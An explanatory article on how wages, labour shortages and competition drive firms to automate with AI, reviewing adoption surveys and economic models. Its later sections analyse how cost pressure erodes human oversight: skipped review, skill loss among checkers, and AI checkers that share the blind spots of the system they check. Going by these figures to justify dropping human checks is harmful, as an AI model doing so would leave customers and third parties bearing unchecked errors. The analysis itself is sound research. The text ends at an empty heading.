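# How labour market and economic pressures shape AI deployment and AI risk

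## The decision to use AI in place of workers

Employers now use artificial intelligence (AI) for some of the work they would otherwise pay people to do, chiefly because of wages, hiring difficulties and the behaviour of rivals. These reasons influence which AI systems developers build and how closely anyone supervises them. The study of these influences draws on labour economics, which has long studied how machines affect jobs, and on research into AI risk, meaning the harm AI systems may do through errors, through misuse, or by acting in ways that the people responsible for them did not intend and cannot correct. Employers determine part of this risk when they decide how much a system may do without a person's approval.

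AI can affect the labour market, but labour shortages and rising wages can also lead firms to invest in AI, as Lee (2026) points out in *Position*, a review of attempts to predict AI's effect on work. A change in employment that looks like a result of AI may therefore be part of the reason a firm invested in it.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. An accounts clerk, for example, enters invoices, chases late payers, answers suppliers' questions and notices when a bill looks wrong. The firm assigns each task to a person or a machine. Moving a task to a machine takes work away from the clerk. It can also make the firm more productive, which raises demand for the remaining tasks, and it may create new tasks, such as sorting out the cases the machine gets wrong. *Displacement* is the loss of work when tasks move to machines,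 whether the firm lays off clerks or never hires the next one.

In *automating use*, AI does a task in place of a person. In *complementary use*, which many sources call augmentation, AI helps a person do it. The distinction is not firm, because a firm can truthfully report only complementary use and still employ fewer people. For example, if a clerk who corrects AI-drafted replies now handles twice as many and the volume of mail stays the same, the firm needs half as many clerks for that task.

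*Adoption* is a firm's decision to start using an AI system. *Deployment* is putting the system to work on real tasks, including setting how much it may do without approval. Suppose two firms buy the same AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself using tools such as a browser. One firm lets the agent pay any invoice under $500, while the other has a clerk approve every payment. Both firms count the same in adoption statistics, but they differ greatly in *human oversight*, which means people checking, approving, interrupting or correcting what the system does.

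### What the firm compares

For a given task, the firm compares the cost of having a person do it with the cost of having AI do it. The cost of using AI consists of the price of the AI, the cost of fitting it into the work, the cost of checking its output (the *verification cost*), and the expected cost of the errors that checking misses, which is their probability times the loss they cause.

The price of the AI is often the smallest cost of adopting it. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) describes how the consultancy KPMG bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP, which any competitor can also buy, and supplied it with 200,000 pages of documentation from past software migrations. Most of the effort went into judging which of three million documents were worth giving it. Adoption is harder to justify financially for firms that have to build their own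 system. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) cites earlier work on computer vision which found that most potential deployments were economically unattractive for such firms.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, put numbers on the checking. GDPval is a test that OpenAI built from real work products in 44 occupations. On a subset of 220 tasks, an experienced professional needed 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at median wages. Reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes, worth $86. Other professionals then compared the model's work with the human's, without labels, and recorded how often the model's was better. Patwardhan and colleagues costed a simple procedure in which the model tries once, an expert reviews the result, and the expert does the whole task if the result is not good enough:

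expected cost = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the price of running the model, R the cost of review, H the cost of the human doing the task, and w the share of attempts in which the model's work was better. Their averages give these approximate sums for two OpenAI models:

| | GPT-4o (w = 12.5%) | GPT-5 (w = 39%) |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | $0.07 | $0.76 |
| Expert redoes failed attempts | $316 | $220 |
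| **Total without review** | **$316** | **$221** |
| Expert review | $86 | $86 |
| **Total with review** | **$402** | **$307** |
| Expert does it all | $361 | $361 |

A manager who budgets for failures but not for the cost of review would conclude that GPT-4o saves $45 per task. Once review is included, GPT-4o loses $41 per task, and the firm would do better to have the expert do the work. GPT-5 still saves money, but far less than its running cost suggests.

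Under this formula, using the model saves money when w is above the break-even point of (M + R) / H, which is about 24% here. Wages barely change that threshold if the reviewer earns the same as the person who would have done the task, because a pay rise then increases R and H together. Higher wages increase the saving on work the model already does well enough, but they do little to justify using a worse model unless the firm also checks the work faster or with cheaper staff.

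If better models raised w to 90%, the total cost would fall to about $123, of which $86 would be human review. Review would then be the largest cost left to cut, which is one reason to expect more pressure to reduce oversight as models improve.

The calculation uses prices and models from 2025 that have long since been overtaken, so its structure is more useful than its results. Patwardhan and colleagues left out the cost of reviewing human work, which is commonly reviewed too, and this makes AI look worse than it should. They also left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which makes AI look better. Expert graders rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing attempts as catastrophic, or at most about 2% of all tasks. This category included wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. On these figures, and ignoring output that was merely useless, dropping the review would save the firm money unless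 a catastrophic error cost it more than about $15,000 on average. Many errors in medicine or finance cost more than that. But the firm counts only the losses it expects to bear itself, so it ignores losses to customers or strangers unless it expects a court, a regulator or damage to its reputation to make it bear them.

### From economic pressure to risk

The wish to cut costs directly affects this comparison, but it is hard to observe. Castellacci reviewed 44 recent studies of AI in firms and found that only four recorded why the firms wanted AI, whether for efficiency, sales or new knowledge. Most of this literature therefore cannot show that a firm adopted AI to save on labour.

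Competition adds to the pressure. A firm that would prefer careful checking may lose customers to a rival that has dropped it and charges less. Firms also compete for workers, and a firm that cannot fill a post may have to choose between using an AI system and leaving the work undone. An unreliable system is more attractive in that situation than when a competent employee is available.

People who fear losing their jobs to AI may resist new tools or campaign for laws against them, though Lee notes that workers may also adopt AI because they think it will make their jobs more secure. People who lose work spend less, and part of that loss falls on firms other than the one that laid them off. This effect, called a *demand externality*, is one reason firms acting separately may automate more than is good for them collectively.

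Such pressures can affect AI risk by influencing which systems get built. If employers pay most for systems that finish work alone, developers have reason to build those before systems that support a person's judgement. The pressures also affect how fast firms deploy what they buy and how much checking they keep, judging by the GDPval calculations. Finally, they affect how much society comes to depend on AI. A firm that has let its experienced staff go cannot easily switch off a faulty system, and if most firms in an industry have done the same, few people may be left who could do the work or recognise that it has gone wrong.

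The pressure to replace workers with AI does not necessarily increase risk. A firm that expects to pay for its errors has a commercial reason to check for them, and resistance from workers can slow a careless deployment.

### Exposure and actual use

To estimate which jobs AI could affect, researchers often measure *exposure*, which is how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is being used for. The widely used scores by Eloundou and colleagues combine experts' and a language model's judgements of which tasks language models can help with. These scores measure potential use, so a high score doesn't show that anyone has lost a job, or that a firm comparing AI with workers would favour AI.

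In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared several AI exposure scores with workers' reported use of generative AI. Their US survey showed workers up to ten main tasks of their occupation and asked which they did and which of those they used generative AI for. Depending on the score, exposure accounted for 5% to 53% of the variation in use across occupations. Clerical and administrative workers used AI less than their scores predicted, possibly because of privacy and compliance rules. Workers with a lot of autonomy tended to use it more. In most occupations and tasks where people used AI, fewer than half of the workers did.

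AI companies measure use from their own records. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorts conversations in its Economic Index by task and by whether the user hands the task over (automation) or works through it with the model (augmentation). Such logs cover many real exchanges but usually lack the user's occupation. Bick and colleagues found that, as a result, the classifier used on OpenAI's data had put more than 15% of chats under editing written material, a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. Most people who edit do so as part of other work, such as preparing a legal brief or a research report. When the logs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft were compared with one another and with the survey, every pairwise correlation was below 0.4. This matters for employment research because several studies use chat logs to decide which occupations count as exposed.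 The logs also can't show whether anyone checked the output or whether the employer then needed fewer people.

Firms that use AI mostly report using it to complement workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper on a special Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26, found that 66% of users relied on AI solely to augment tasks and that 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment.

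### How many firms and workers use AI

Serious surveys found that in late 2025 about 18% of US firms used AI, about 41% of US workers used it, and 78% of the workforce had an employer that used it. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) note in *Firm Data on AI* that published estimates of AI use have differed by more than a factor of ten.

In the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) attributes most of the gap to what each survey counts. The 18% comes from the Census Bureau, which counts every business once. About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, and together they account for some 27% of jobs. Those with 250 or more employees make up under 1% of firms but provide 56% of jobs, and they adopt AI most. The 78% comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives, which weights each firm by its headcount, so if a company of 10,000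 uses AI in one department, all 10,000 people count. Allen therefore treats this figure as an upper limit on access to AI at work. The 41% comes from asking workers whether they use generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

Weighting explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that weighting by employment raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%, still far below the 78% from the Atlanta sample. John Haltiwanger, an economist who worked on the Census study, offers an explanation in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026). The Atlanta sample had only about 1,000 firms, and when his team looked at larger firms in AI-intensive sectors in the Census data, they found rates of 50% to 70%. If he is right, the 78% describes such firms better than it describes the economy. Allen adds that executives may know more about AI use than whoever fills in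 the Census form, but may also feel pressure to report it as a sign of efficiency. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, found industries where firms reported much AI use but workers reported little, probably because the workers did not see the systems in use.

Changing the wording of a survey question can nearly double the reported share of firms that use AI. Until late 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. When it asked instead about "any of its business functions", the figure rose to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The earlier wording had largely missed uses in marketing and accounting. The true figure may be higher still, because the European survey asks about eight specific technologies, which tends to find more use than one general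 question.

| Measure (US) | Late 2025 | Latest in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any business function | about 18% | 25.0% (to 1 November) |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% | no later figure |
| Workers using generative AI for their job | 41% | 40.5% (August) |
| Workforce at firms using AI, from executives | 78% | no later figure |

Census rounds with the same wording give the safest comparison over time. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of those rounds by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts the share of firms using AI at 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) notes that the Census Bureau then changed "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence" in its question to comply with an executive order. The next two rounds gave 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new term does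 not seem to have affected responses much. Among firms with at least 250 employees, Willison's average for the six rounds before the change was 40.7%.

Use by individual workers has not followed the same trend. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that it was 40.7% in November 2025 and 45.2% in May 2026. By August it was back to 40.5%, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which reports the same survey series. One low reading may be a quirk of the sample, but it does not support the idea that more workers take up AI each quarter. Most workers who use AI also use it lightly, as generative AI accounted for only 5.3% of all US work hours in August.

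## Models of why firms automate, and when they automate too much

Adoption statistics do not show why firms want AI or whether they would be better off using less of it. Economists study both questions with formal models. A model can identify the conditions under which firms would automate too much, but it cannot establish what firms actually do. In most of the models below, those conditions concern the income of people who lose their jobs.

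### When scarce labour encourages invention

*Induced innovation* is the idea that when an input such as labour is scarce or expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. The economist John Hicks proposed it in 1932, and historians later used it to explain why some countries mechanised before others. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) gives two examples. H. J. Habakkuk attributed the rapid mechanisation of nineteenth-century American industry to a shortage of workers. Robert Allen argued that the spinning jenny spread quickly in Britain but slowly in France and India because wages were lower there, so the machine saved less money.

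Employers can also respond to higher wages without any invention. As Hicks explains in *The Theory of Wages*, when one kind of labour becomes more expensive, employers have a reason to use less of it and more of other inputs. A firm does this when it buys an existing AI system after a pay rise. Induced innovation happens earlier, when a developer builds such a system because it expects many firms to want one.

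Scarce labour can also discourage invention, Acemoglu points out, because it leaves fewer workers to use a new technology and lowers the profits of the firms that might pay for it. Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool that lets each nurse see more patients. A hospital with 100 nurses gains more from the tool than one with 50, so a shortage of nurses shrinks the market for it. A machine that does the nurses' rounds by itself, however, is worth most to a hospital that cannot find nurses.

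Acemoglu's general condition concerns the *marginal product of labour*, which is the extra output from one more worker. If Y is output, L the number of workers and θ the level of technology, scarce labour encourages better technology when

∂²Y / ∂L∂θ < 0

Acemoglu calls a technology strongly labour saving if improving it lowers the marginal product of labour. This is mathematically equivalent to saying that having fewer workers raises the value of better technology. If improvements instead raise the marginal product of labour, the technology is strongly labour complementary, and scarce labour discourages improvement. Most standard models of economic growth assume that technology is labour complementary in this sense, while models in which machines take over workers' tasks tend to make it labour saving.

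This suggests that high wages and labour shortages, even if they do not increase the total amount of invention, strengthen demand for AI systems that work alone and may weaken demand for those that help people work.

Induced advances in Acemoglu's theory also depend on how firms obtain technology. If competing firms choose the technology that gives them the most output net of its cost, a slight change in their choice cannot raise net output, because net output is already at its maximum. Induced advances therefore require something more, such as a supplier with monopoly power that develops a technology and sells it to many firms. The AI industry looks more like this case, since a few developers sell models to many firms.

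### New tasks and "so-so" automation

A technology's effect on workers depends partly on how much money it saves. If a firm pays a worker $100 to do a task, an AI system that does it for $95 saves the firm $5, and one that does it for $10 saves $90. The worker loses $100 in wages either way. But the savings can go towards lower prices, higher profits or more production, all of which can create demand for work elsewhere, and the $10 system leaves far more money for this than the $95 system.

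The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call automation "so-so" when, like the $95 system, it displaces workers without adding much output. A firm may still adopt it for even a small saving. If the $95 system's errors cost customers an average of $6 per task, and the customers cannot make the firm pay, the firm still saves $5 per task but society as a whole loses $1.

In the past, new tasks have made up for much of the work that machines took over. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, but they do not treat it as guaranteed. Axios' *The problem with automation* (2019) reported their conclusion that automation since the 1980s had worsened inequality, held back wages and hurt productivity. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites later research by David Autor and colleagues, who found that displacement had intensified over four decades and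 that new work had not always kept pace.

### The AI Layoff Trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas start from the period before new work arrives, when layoffs reduce the spending that firms depend on. They use a model to explain why firms that foresee this loss might still lay off workers.

The model has N identical firms in one sector, and each decides what share of its tasks to automate. The symbols below come from the paper, but the example values were added to make the sums easy to follow. The symbol w now stands for the wage.

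| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| w | Wage per task | 1 |
| c | Cost of having AI do the task | 0.5 |
| λ | Share of workers' income spent on the sector's products | 0.5 |
| η | Share of lost wages that displaced workers recover | 0.4 |
| k | How quickly integration costs rise | 1 |
| N | Number of firms | 10 |

Each automated task saves the firm s = w − c, which is 0.5. The displaced worker recovers 40% of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the remaining 60% on the sector's products. The sector therefore loses sales of

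ℓ = λ(1 − η)w = 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.3

The firms sell the same product at the same price, so they share this loss equally. The firm that automated the task loses ℓ/N, or 0.03, and its nine rivals together lose the other 0.27, which is the demand externality.

Firms automate the easiest tasks first. Once a firm has automated a share *a* of its tasks, the next one costs ka to integrate, and the firm stops when this cost equals what it gains from the task:

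ka = s − ℓ/N, which gives a = 0.5 − 0.03 = 47%

If the ten firms chose a single rate to maximise their combined profit, they would count the whole loss of sales:

ka = s − ℓ, which gives a = 0.5 − 0.3 = 20%

Compared with no automation, a firm's profit per original worker changes by sa − ℓā − ka²/2, where ā is the average automation rate across the sector and ka²/2 is the total integration cost. Each firm gains 0.020 if every firm automates 20% of its tasks, but loses 0.016 if every firm automates 47%. The higher rate is also worse for workers, whose income falls by 28% rather than 12%.

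A firm that understood all this would still choose 47%, as the profit changes for a single firm show:

| | Other nine firms automate 20% | Other nine firms automate 47% |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm automates 20%** | +0.020 | −0.053 |
| **This firm automates 47%** | +0.056 | −0.016 |

Moving from 20% to 47% raises the firm's profit by 0.036 whatever its rivals do, which makes it a dominant strategy. Foreseeing what its rivals will do therefore gives the firm no reason to automate less.

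Most of the excess automation in this example is so-so automation. The last task each firm automates costs 0.5 to run and 0.47 to integrate, compared with a wage of 1. The firm therefore saves only 0.03, while the sector loses 0.3 in sales.

### More competitors and better AI

In this model, competition makes excessive automation worse. The gap between the share of tasks firms automate and the share that would be best for them jointly is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, which grows with the number of firms, N. With the example values, a monopolist would automate 20% of tasks, two firms would each automate 35%, ten would each automate 47%, and a very large number would each automate close to 50%. Two firms are enough to produce half of the largest possible gap, so the result does not depend on an unusually fragmented industry.

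Cheaper AI increases automation without necessarily widening the gap between how much firms automate and what would be jointly best. If the cost of AI fell from 0.5 to 0.3, firms would automate 67% of tasks when 40% was jointly best, and the gap would still be 27 percentage points. Each firm's profit per worker would now rise by 0.044, compared with 0.080 at the jointly best level. Firms can therefore be in the trap while their profits are growing. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose testing the model by looking for mass layoffs together with falling profits. Finding both would support the model, but rising profits would not refute it.

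AI that produces more output per task does widen the gap. A firm that automates can produce more than its rivals and take some of their sales, which gives it another reason to automate. When all firms do this, none gains market share, and their customers have no more money to spend than before. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. They acknowledge that their measure of welfare counts money, not goods. Prices fall when output rises, so people may be better off overall even though the gap has grown.

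The argument applies to AI that replaces workers and may not hold for other uses. Gans (2022), in *AI Adoption in a Competitive Market*, models AI as a way to predict demand, which lets a firm employ more labour when prices will be high and less when they will be low. As more firms do this, prices vary less and the predictions lose value. If extra labour adds little output, firms that use AI also produce less on average, which raises prices and benefits rivals that have not adopted it. Competition may then do little to speed up adoption.

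### Which policies would change the decision

In the Layoff Trap, a policy reduces over-automation only if it changes what a firm gains from automating one more task. The simplest such policy is a Pigouvian tax, a charge on each automated task equal to the sales that rivals lose (0.3 − 0.03 = 0.27). With this tax, the firm stops automating when ka = 0.5 − 0.27 − 0.03, so it automates 20% of its tasks.

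| Policy | Firms automate | Jointly best rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 20% |
| Universal basic income | 47% | 20% |
| Tax on profits | 47% | 20% |
| Workers receive all profits | 44.5% | 20% |
| Pact among five of the ten firms | 35% (members), 47% (others) | 20% |
| Displaced workers recover 70% of lost wages, up from 40% | 48.5% | 35% |
| Tax of 0.27 per automated task | 20% | 20% |

A universal basic income adds the same amount to spending whether or not a firm automates its next task, so it leaves the decision unchanged. A 30% tax on profits takes the same share at every automation rate, so the most profitable rate before the tax is still the most profitable after it. These results depend on how Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas define the policies. Paying the basic income only to displaced workers would raise η and narrow the gap.

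Under a voluntary pact, all ten firms could agree on 20% automation, but each would then gain 0.036 by breaking the agreement, and its rivals could not easily observe how much it had automated. A tax authority could check more easily than rivals because it can demand payroll and procurement records, although measuring automated tasks would still be difficult. Firms might also move the work to a country without the tax.

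The case for the tax weakens if automation becomes very easy. If k fell from 1 to 0.2, firms would automate everything, and this would also maximise their joint profit, which would rise by 0.10 per worker. Slowing automation would no longer benefit the firms as a group, but workers would lose 60% of their income, which would still be a problem. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that if AI's advantage becomes large enough, the right policy is a basic income funded by a tax on profits, because there is no longer any excess automation to prevent.

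Atolia, Holland and Kreamer study a question closer to this in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*. They ask which policy workers would vote for, and find that it includes a partial basic income, funded in the long run by taxing capital at a higher rate than labour. This does not really contradict the other paper, which is about correcting firms' decisions rather than sharing the proceeds.

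### Whether the lost spending comes back

The Layoff Trap exists only if the firms lose some of the displaced workers' spending. If the workers quickly found other jobs at the same pay, η would be 1, ℓ would be zero, and firms would automate 50%, which would also be the best rate for them jointly. If automation moved people into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, because each would ignore the extra sales it was creating for its rivals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect η to be below 1, citing research in which displaced workers had large and persistent earnings losses. That research is about older waves of job loss, and workers laid off because of AI could find new jobs faster or more slowly.

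Falling wages would reduce excess automation somewhat. If the wage dropped from 1 to 0.8 as people lost work, automation would save less, and firms would automate about 28% of tasks when 6% was jointly best. The gap would narrow from 27 to 22 percentage points, but the people still employed would earn a fifth less.

The basic model makes the strong assumption that owners spend nothing in the sector, but relaxing it has less effect than one might expect. If owners spent half of their profits on the sector's products, firms in the example would still automate 44.5% of tasks. This is because the last tasks a firm automates save it very little, so its owners have hardly any extra money to spend, while the displaced workers have lost most of their pay.

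A broader objection is that the money goes to other sectors and creates work there. The economist Brian Albrecht argues in *You are not a horse* that one should ask what people buy with the money AI saves them. Demand for human labour depends on total spending, on how much of it goes to activities that involve people, and on how much human work those activities contain. Displacement in some activities is therefore not enough to make demand for human labour collapse. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that wealthy owners save much of their extra income or spend it on luxuries, and that firms which make everyday goods cannot quickly switch to luxury products. Their reply may explain why the original firms lose sales, but it does not show that sales fall across the whole economy. If luxury spending employs the displaced workers, it raises η and shrinks the externality.

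In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Albrecht also objects to a popular scenario in which layoffs and falling spending feed each other without limit. Albrecht argues that prices would limit this spiral, because they fall when supply grows and people then buy more. *The Layoff Trap* already includes falling prices. In its basic version, firms produce the same quantity whether people or AI do the work, so when spending falls, the price falls until everything sells. The lower price does not restore the firms' revenue, but buyers get the same goods for less money, a benefit that the model's profit and income figures leave out.

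The most serious objection is that lower interest rates would keep total demand from falling. When income moves from workers to owners, who save more of it, interest rates should fall until other people borrow and spend the extra savings. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that there would be no case for their tax if this adjustment worked smoothly. They argue that it fails when interest rates are already near zero and cannot fall much further, or when displaced workers cannot borrow against their future earnings. But their model does not include savings or interest rates, so they have not derived this claim from it. They describe the trap as a structural vulnerability and do not claim to have found it operating at the present scale of displacement.

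Models of the whole economy can lead to quite different conclusions. In Jackson and Kanik (2026), *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, workers whom AI replaces move to other tasks at lower pay, while total output grows. Wages rise faster than output for people who help build AI, and at the same rate as output for workers such as doctors and teachers, who neither help build AI nor are replaced by it. Because total output is larger, a government can compensate the workers who lose pay without slowing automation. Jackson and Kanik also find that a monopoly supplier of AI would slow adoption by charging more, which would protect some workers' wages but reduce total output.

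Whether AI raises or lowers household consumption can depend on who owns the gains. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, compares two scenarios in an economy with flexible prices. In the first, AI replaces many low-skilled workers and makes it harder for them to move into skilled jobs, existing equipment becomes obsolete, few households own the gains, and consumption falls. In the second, AI raises productivity more and displaces fewer workers, more households own the gains, and consumption rises. A rough comparison with US data places the current economy near the boundary between the two. Bayraktar assumed several important values instead of estimating them, so the comparison does not establish which way the economy is heading.

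### When each firm's choice depends on the others

In the Layoff Trap, a firm gains the same amount from automating more whatever its rivals do. In *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026), the gain depends on rivals' choices because of how firms pay for people and for AI. The model covers local service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that already use AI and must decide whether to keep a full team of specialists alongside it. The firm has to pay the team even when business is slow, but the team improves the service and leaves the firm with more of each dollar of sales. A firm that relies on AI pays mostly by use.

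Two outcomes can both be stable. Suppose a firm with a full team keeps 80% of its sales after paying for AI and spends $30,000 on wages, while a firm that automates keeps 60% and spends $10,000 on wages. Keeping the full team is worth the extra $20,000 in wages only if sales exceed $100,000. Local wages and profits support sales of $110,000 per firm if all the firms keep their teams, but only $90,000 if they all automate.

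| Profit | Sales of $110,000 (others keep teams) | Sales of $90,000 (others automate) |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm keeps its team** | $58,000 | $42,000 |
| **This firm automates** | $56,000 | $44,000 |

Each firm now does best by copying the others. They all earn more if they all keep their teams than if they all automate, but once the others have automated, a firm that rebuilds its team alone loses $2,000. Expectations can therefore decide the outcome. If firms expect the local market to shrink, they cut staff, which helps to shrink it.

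The best policy also changes. A permanent tax is unnecessary, because firms will keep their teams once enough others do. Banerjee and Wang propose charging automated firms, and paying the money directly to firms that keep their teams, until the teams are back. But rebuilding teams is expensive, and if too few remain, the best policy in their model is to let automation continue. Local ownership of the firms doesn't necessarily help either, because the fees for AI still leave the region.

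This model bears more directly on AI risk than the Layoff Trap does, because Banerjee and Wang count verification and accountability among the things specialists provide. A slump in sales could lead firms to lay off the people who check the AI's work, even if the AI had not become more reliable.

### Too much automation too soon

Firms may also automate too quickly, even if they end up automating the right amount. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, study workers who need time to move to another occupation and cannot borrow enough to support themselves in the meantime. Their income is low at first and recovers later, so an extra dollar in the first few years is worth more to them than the market interest rate implies. Firms use the market rate to decide when to automate, so they don't account for how much the early loss of income hurts these workers.

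The inefficiency that Beraja and Zorzi describe does not depend on lost sales and would arise even with a single firm, whereas the Layoff Trap disappears under monopoly. The two papers also differ on the purpose of a tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that firms would jointly benefit from automating less even if nobody cared about workers, while Beraja and Zorzi would slow automation to protect workers during the transition.

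Beraja and Zorzi fitted a larger version of their model to US data, including wages by occupation since 1980. Without intervention, automation got halfway to its final level in 16 years. The best policy extended this to 22 years, with a tax that started at about 5%, rose to 7% over a decade and fell to roughly zero by year 25. Workers in automated occupations gained the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption. Other workers lost 0.19% and new generations lost 0.08%, which left an overall gain of 0.20%. The size of the gain is sensitive to the modelling, and was 4% in the 2022 working-paper version. Wage supplements could help workers in automated occupations just as much, but would cost about $20,000 per worker.

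A shortage of retraining places can also make fast automation harmful. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, assumes that AI will eventually take over a fixed amount of work and varies only how long this takes. Retraining courses, instructors and advisers can handle only a limited number of people each year. If AI displaces workers faster than that, a queue forms, and the longer people expect to wait, the more of them leave the labour force for a disability benefit or early retirement.

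Levy Yeyati compares a transition in which adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level with one that takes 4.4 years. The share of displaced workers who permanently leave the labour force rises from 8% in the slow transition to 26% in the fast one. Faster adoption also brings the productivity gains forward. To offset the harm, the remaining adoption has to raise labour productivity by 7.2% if time outside work has some value to the people who leave, or by 12.0% if only market output counts.

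A firm that automates lengthens the queue of displaced workers but doesn't pay for the harm this does to the others in it. At the peak of the slower transition, one additional displaced worker costs the others the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, and five years later the figure is 0.46. A firm can therefore profit from automating early even when everyone together would be better off if it waited. More retraining capacity would usually reduce the harm from a faster transition, but not always. When capacity is extremely scarce, so many people give up even in the slower transition that speeding it up does less additional harm.

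## Models of how cost pressure weakens oversight and human influence

Most of the models above are about workers' income and assume that AI does its tasks properly. Other models drop that assumption. Some are about whether a firm trying to save money will pay people to check its AI systems' output. Others are about how much influence people would keep over firms and governments that no longer needed their labour.

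### When checking costs more than the work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of having AI do a task is falling much faster than the cost of checking whether it did the task well. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Computing power and accumulated data lower the cost of doing the task, but the cost of checking it depends on people's time and experience, and on how long errors take to appear. A compiler reveals some programming mistakes in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment may take years to become apparent, and someone has to remain responsible for it throughout.

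In the core model, each task has two costs:

cost of automating = i / K

cost of verifying = w × t / S

Here i is the difficulty of the task on a scale from 0 to 1, K the available computing power and knowledge, w the wage, t the time until the true result is known, and S the experience of the people checking. A firm uses AI when automating costs less than the wage. It can afford to check the result when verifying costs less than a budget, B. Suppose the wage for a task is $100 and the firm will spend up to $40 on checking. Some invented costs show the four possible outcomes:

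| Task | Cost of using AI | Cost of checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code that automatic tests cover | $2 | $5 | AI does it, and the firm checks |
| Planning a client's pension | $3 | $400 | AI does it, and nobody checks |
| Fitting a kitchen | $500 | $10 | A person does it, and the firm checks |
| Choosing which start-up to fund | $500 | $400 | A person does it, and nobody checks |

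Catalini and colleagues call the pension plan's situation the "Runaway Risk Zone". More computing power would eventually make AI cheap enough to choose the start-up too, but it would not make that choice any easier to check, so the choice would then fall in the same zone.

In this model, a pay rise encourages unchecked automation in two ways. If the wage rises from $100 to $120, an AI system that costs $110 becomes worth using, while the cost of a check rises from $38 to $45.60, which exceeds the $40 checking budget. Wages matter more here than in the GDPval calculation because that budget is fixed. If the firm raised it in proportion to wages, the pay rise would still encourage automation but would no longer discourage checking.

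A firm may knowingly deploy work it has not checked if other people bear most of the harm. Suppose AI does a $100 task for $5, a thorough check costs $60, and unchecked errors cause $80 of harm on average. Counting everyone's losses, the work costs $65 with the check and $85 without it. But a firm that bears only a quarter of the harm expects the unchecked work to cost it $25, so it skips the check. It would pay for the check only if it bore more than three-quarters of the harm. This is why Catalini and colleagues favour strict liability and compulsory insurance. They add that one firm's checking also produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that other firms can use, which gives each firm a further reason to leave the checking to others.

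### Who will be able to check

Checking also becomes more expensive if experienced people become scarce. In the model, people gain experience by doing routine work or practising in simulations, and lose it at a steady rate. If automation halved the time people spent on routine work and nothing replaced it, experience would eventually halve and every check would cost twice as much. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop" because it starts when firms stop giving routine work to junior staff.

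People who keep their jobs may lose skill too. *The Institutional Window* (2026) sets out a result, credited to Singh and colleagues, about the share of cases people must work on themselves to stay able to do the job without AI. In the basic version, they learn only from cases where they are engaged and the AI fails, and they lose skill whenever they leave a case to the AI. The share needed to keep skill constant is

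h = γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ the speed of learning and γ the speed of forgetting. If people learn ten times as fast as they forget, they must work on half of all cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and on 91% when it fails 1% of the time. That would cancel most of the savings from using AI.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking correct output. *The Institutional Window* also considers the case where they do learn from it. If checking a correct answer taught people half as much as catching a failure, they would need to work on only about 17% of cases at a failure rate of 1%, and that share would hardly change as the AI improved. Experiments would have to determine whether doctors or programmers learn this way.

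Firms can also have one AI system check another, which costs little and gets cheaper as computing does, but the two systems may make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI system gets 5% of items wrong. If the checker misses one error in twenty, whatever the cause of the error, 0.25% of items will still be wrong after checking. If it shares the first system's weaknesses and misses 60% of the errors, 3% of items will still be wrong, twelve times as many, even though the firm's records will show that every item was checked.

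The whole argument depends on the assumption that human checking stays expensive. The GDPval figures, in which review cost far more than running the model, are partly consistent with this, but they do not show whether review is getting cheaper. Catalini and colleagues accept that some output, including mathematical proofs, is much easier to check than to produce, but they do not measure how much of the economy's work is like that. They also take wages and checking budgets as given in their core model, and count unchecked AI work as adding nothing to useful output, although much of it would presumably be fine.

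### The contracting paradox

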